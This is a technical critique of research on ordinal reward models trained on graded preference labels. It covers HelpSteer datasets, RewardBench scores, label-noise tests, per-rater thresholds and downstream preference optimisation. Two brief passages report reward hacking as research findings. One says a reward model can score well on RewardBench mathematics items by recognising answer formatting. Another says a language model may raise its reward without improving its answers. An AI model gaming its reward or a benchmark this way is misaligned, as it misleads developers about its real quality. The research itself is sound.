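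Chance seems to affect the scores a good deal. Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral 7B, so the two should behave alike, yet soft labels on HelpSteer2 scored 0.694 with one and 0.807 with the other. The researchers ran each combination with a single random seed, so we can't tell how much scores vary from run to run. They also left the plain Bradley–Terry loss out of these comparisons.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the correct and incorrect answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions are formatted differently, so a reward model can gain points by recognising the format.

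### Predicting how much better an answer is

A reward model with thresholds can also predict the label itself. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric likelihood model predicted the exact level for 29.7 per cent and came within one level for 72.5 per cent.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, about 85 per cent within one level. It comes from validation data for HelpSteer3, a dataset more than four times as large, and about 55 per cent of predictions on that data were exact. The researchers also used validation accuracy to choose which version of each model to keep, which may have raised the figure slightly.

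In HelpSteer2 as a whole, about 22 per cent of labels are 0 and another 33 per cent are 1 or −1, so always predicting a tie, without looking at the answers, would come within one level about 55 per cent of the time. The model's 72.5 per cent is a modest improvement on that.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether developers could get the same benefit by adding thresholds to a finished reward model. They trained models with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, froze them, and fitted the thresholds. The models' predictions were within one level of the actual rating for only 37 to 49 per cent of held-out pairs, worse than always predicting a tie.

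Such a poor result suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted the thresholds. They used the same pairs that the reward models had trained on, and a model usually puts a wider gap between the two scores in a pair it has trained on. The margin model was within one level for 77.8 per cent of its training pairs but only 48.7 per cent of new ones. Fitting the thresholds to new pairs would be a fairer test of whether joint training is necessary.

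### Are the errors really smaller?

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the size of the gap between the two scores indicates how confident it was. Afsharrad and colleagues compared two Llama models trained on HelpSteer2, one with the plain loss and one with the ordinal symmetric likelihood loss. On RewardBench, the plain model made 433 errors with an average gap of 3.83, and the ordinal model made 282 with an average gap of 0.50. The paper describes the drop in average gap as an 87 per cent reduction in error severity.

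The 87 per cent drop in average error depends on the units of reward, unlike the 35 per cent drop in the number of errors. The plain loss always favours wider gaps between rewards, while the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards within a few points of zero. Multiplying the ordinal model's rewards and thresholds by 7.6 would make its average error as large as the plain model's without changing any ranking.

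Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its average gap on correctly ranked pairs would remove the units, but the paper does not report this ratio. If the gaps on correctly ranked pairs also shrank by 87 per cent, the reduction is not specific to the ordinal model's mistakes.

The claim has some merit. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 3.83 implies a 98 per cent probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so the plain model does look overconfident. But a developer could also reduce that overconfidence by dividing all the rewards by a constant, without collecting graded preferences.

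### What the shifted labels test

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training labels for the same base model and dataset. In what they call systematic shift noise, a label moves one level up or down, depending on a coin toss.

| Training labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| All shifted by one level | 0.846 | 0.647 |
| Half replaced at random | 0.757 | 0.629 |
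| All replaced at random | 0.532 | 0.452 |

They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. However, the thresholds could move to compensate for a bias that shifts all raters' labels the same way, such as saying "better" whenever they should have said "slightly better", but not for a coin toss, which has no consistent direction. The symmetric model could not even absorb a shared shift towards the first answer, because its thresholds must mirror each other.

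A simpler explanation is that the shifts never reverse a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better", and both benchmarks check only which answer gets the higher reward. Replacing half the labels at random lowers accuracy more because it reverses about a fifth of the preferences. The test therefore suggests that accuracy on these benchmarks hardly depends on the exact level.

The test also doesn't show that raters use the levels in order, because the researchers added the noise after the raters had chosen their labels. Swapping "slightly better" and "much better" throughout the training data, while leaving the preferred answer unchanged, would be more informative. If accuracy stayed the same, the order of the levels would be contributing little to it.

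### The model assumes the order

The method cannot detect whether raters misorder the levels, because Afsharrad and colleagues keep the thresholds in order by adding a positive amount to each one to get the next. If raters used "better" for smaller differences than "slightly better", the step between the two could shrink towards zero but never become negative. Bock's nominal response model, applied to the reward gap, could test the order of the levels.

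The labels are also rounded averages of the raters' scores, and Nvidia's averaging assumes equal steps between scores. HelpSteer2's raters had no option for a tie, so its 0s come from pairs they disagreed on. The ordinal model treats a 0 as a small difference between the answers, but the raters may have seen a large difference and disagreed about which answer was better. The learned thresholds therefore describe the averaged labels rather than the points at which a person switches from one label to the next.

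The held-out-rater test in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* is weaker evidence for the levels than it appears. When the other raters agreed on the better answer, the held-out rater sided with them 96.4 per cent of the time if their average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100 per cent if it was higher.

Nvidia's filtering seems to guarantee the 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each HelpSteer3 pair and dropped the pair if those labels were more than two points apart. If two raters choose 2 and a third slightly prefers the other answer (−1), the labels are three points apart and the pair is dropped. Meta's finding that reward model accuracy rose with each level of preference is better evidence that the levels are ordered, because Meta trained its reward model without them.

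### One set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad and colleagues fit the same thresholds for all raters, which in HelpSteer3 means more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. If one rater says "much better" where another says "slightly better" for the same perceived difference, the fitted thresholds can only be a compromise between the two raters' own.

Such differences are most harmful when particular raters label particular kinds of prompt. HelpSteer3's labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" for one answer or the other, while its multilingual labels, which came from raters recruited by a different company, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company that recruited the other raters may have trained them to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

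Neither explanation fits all the data. The same company recruited the coding raters and the HelpSteer2 raters, yet the HelpSteer2 labels cluster around 0, and the coding and multilingual prompts came from the same source. But if the multilingual raters did use weaker labels than the coding raters for the same perceived difference, shared thresholds would make the reward model learn narrower gaps between multilingual answers than between other answers that differ just as much.

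A common correction gives each rater a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a "rationality" parameter for each rater that sets how predictable their choices are. In the ordered logit, multiplying the reward gap by this number would move all of a rater's thresholds in or out together, so it could not represent someone who uses "slightly better" for a wide range of differences and "better" for a narrow one.

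Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits two numbers per rater after the reward model is finished:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

A rater with a high offset gives everything a high score, and a rater with a steep slope exaggerates differences. Estimates from a few ratings are noisy, so Raj moves each one towards the average for all raters, and moves it further when it is less certain. Compared with using one line for everyone, this reduced the prediction error by 8.6 per cent for 1,394 people who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and by 9.7 per cent for the harm ratings in *PluriHarms*.

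Most of the gain comes from the offsets, and some of it appears even when the rewards are shuffled, because knowing that a person tends to give high scores helps predict their next score. An offset cancels when the same rater compares two answers, so the benefit for graded preferences would probably be smaller. The correction left ranking accuracy unchanged at 68.3 per cent, as it must when every slope is positive. It is an interval correction, and Raj excludes a dataset of ordinal preferences from its scope.

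*ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on evaluating edited images, comes closer to personal thresholds. It replaces each rater's scores from 1 to 5 with their position in that rater's own distribution. If 70 per cent of a rater's scores are below 4 and 20 per cent are 4s, a 4 from that rater counts as the 80th percentile. If another rater gives 20 per cent of scores below 4 and 50 per cent 4s, a 4 counts as the 45th. The method then averages the percentiles and converts the result to a position on a normal curve.

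This conversion handles both uneven steps and leniency, but only if the raters see similar mixtures of outputs. A rater who got the worst outputs would look harsh, and the conversion would hide how bad those outputs were.

None of these methods estimates a separate set of thresholds for each rater from graded preferences. That would be difficult with HelpSteer3, because each person contributed only about 20 of the labels that Nvidia kept. A sensible start would be to pull each rater's thresholds towards the group's, as Raj does with slopes and offsets.

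A reward model can also predict a probability for each possible rating of an answer instead of a single reward. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this, then calculates the chance that a rating drawn for one answer is higher than a rating drawn for the other, which requires only the order of the ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models with a single output gave similar rewards whether raters agreed or were divided, while models that predicted a distribution were better at identifying divisive pairs. A distribution can represent disagreement, but it can't show whether raters have different thresholds or different views of the answers.

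### Effects on the trained language model

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses "ordinal" for comparisons that record only which answer is better, and proves that no training method can always find the most preferred language model from such data. For example, one model might phrase most answers slightly better, while another avoids a dangerous error in a few. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each difference matters.

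Learned thresholds provide only part of that information, because they are still measured in units of the randomness in raters' choices. A wide step between two levels does not mean that people would give up many slight improvements to avoid one serious harm.

Afsharrad and colleagues derive an ordinal version of direct preference optimisation but do not test it. They replace the reward gap with a quantity calculated from how much more likely each answer has become during training, then apply the same thresholds and losses.

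The closest experiments, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use fixed margins, which the paper distinguishes from a true ordinal model. It trained two sizes of Llama on HelpSteer3, and a separate reward model compared their answers to 800 prompts with those of models trained without strength labels. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, counting ties as half a win.

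| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| SimPO, which ignores strength and adjusts for length | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margins, length adjustment and a learned scale for each prompt | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Fixed margins made no clear difference for the smaller model and a small difference for the larger one. The learned scale changes how sensitive training is to a shortfall from the margin, depending on the prompt. Removing it lowered the best method's result from 65.3 per cent to 56.6, so most of the improvement does not come from the margins alone.

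Small improvements in a reward model's benchmark score may not improve the language model trained with it either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained language models with many reward models and found similar results for all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better language model. It mattered more whether the language model could raise its reward without improving its answers.

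A test of the ordinal losses would need to separate the effects of their accuracy and their narrower spread of rewards, since either could affect training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) provides a suitable design, in which researchers train the same language model with reward models that differ in accuracy and in how much their rewards vary.
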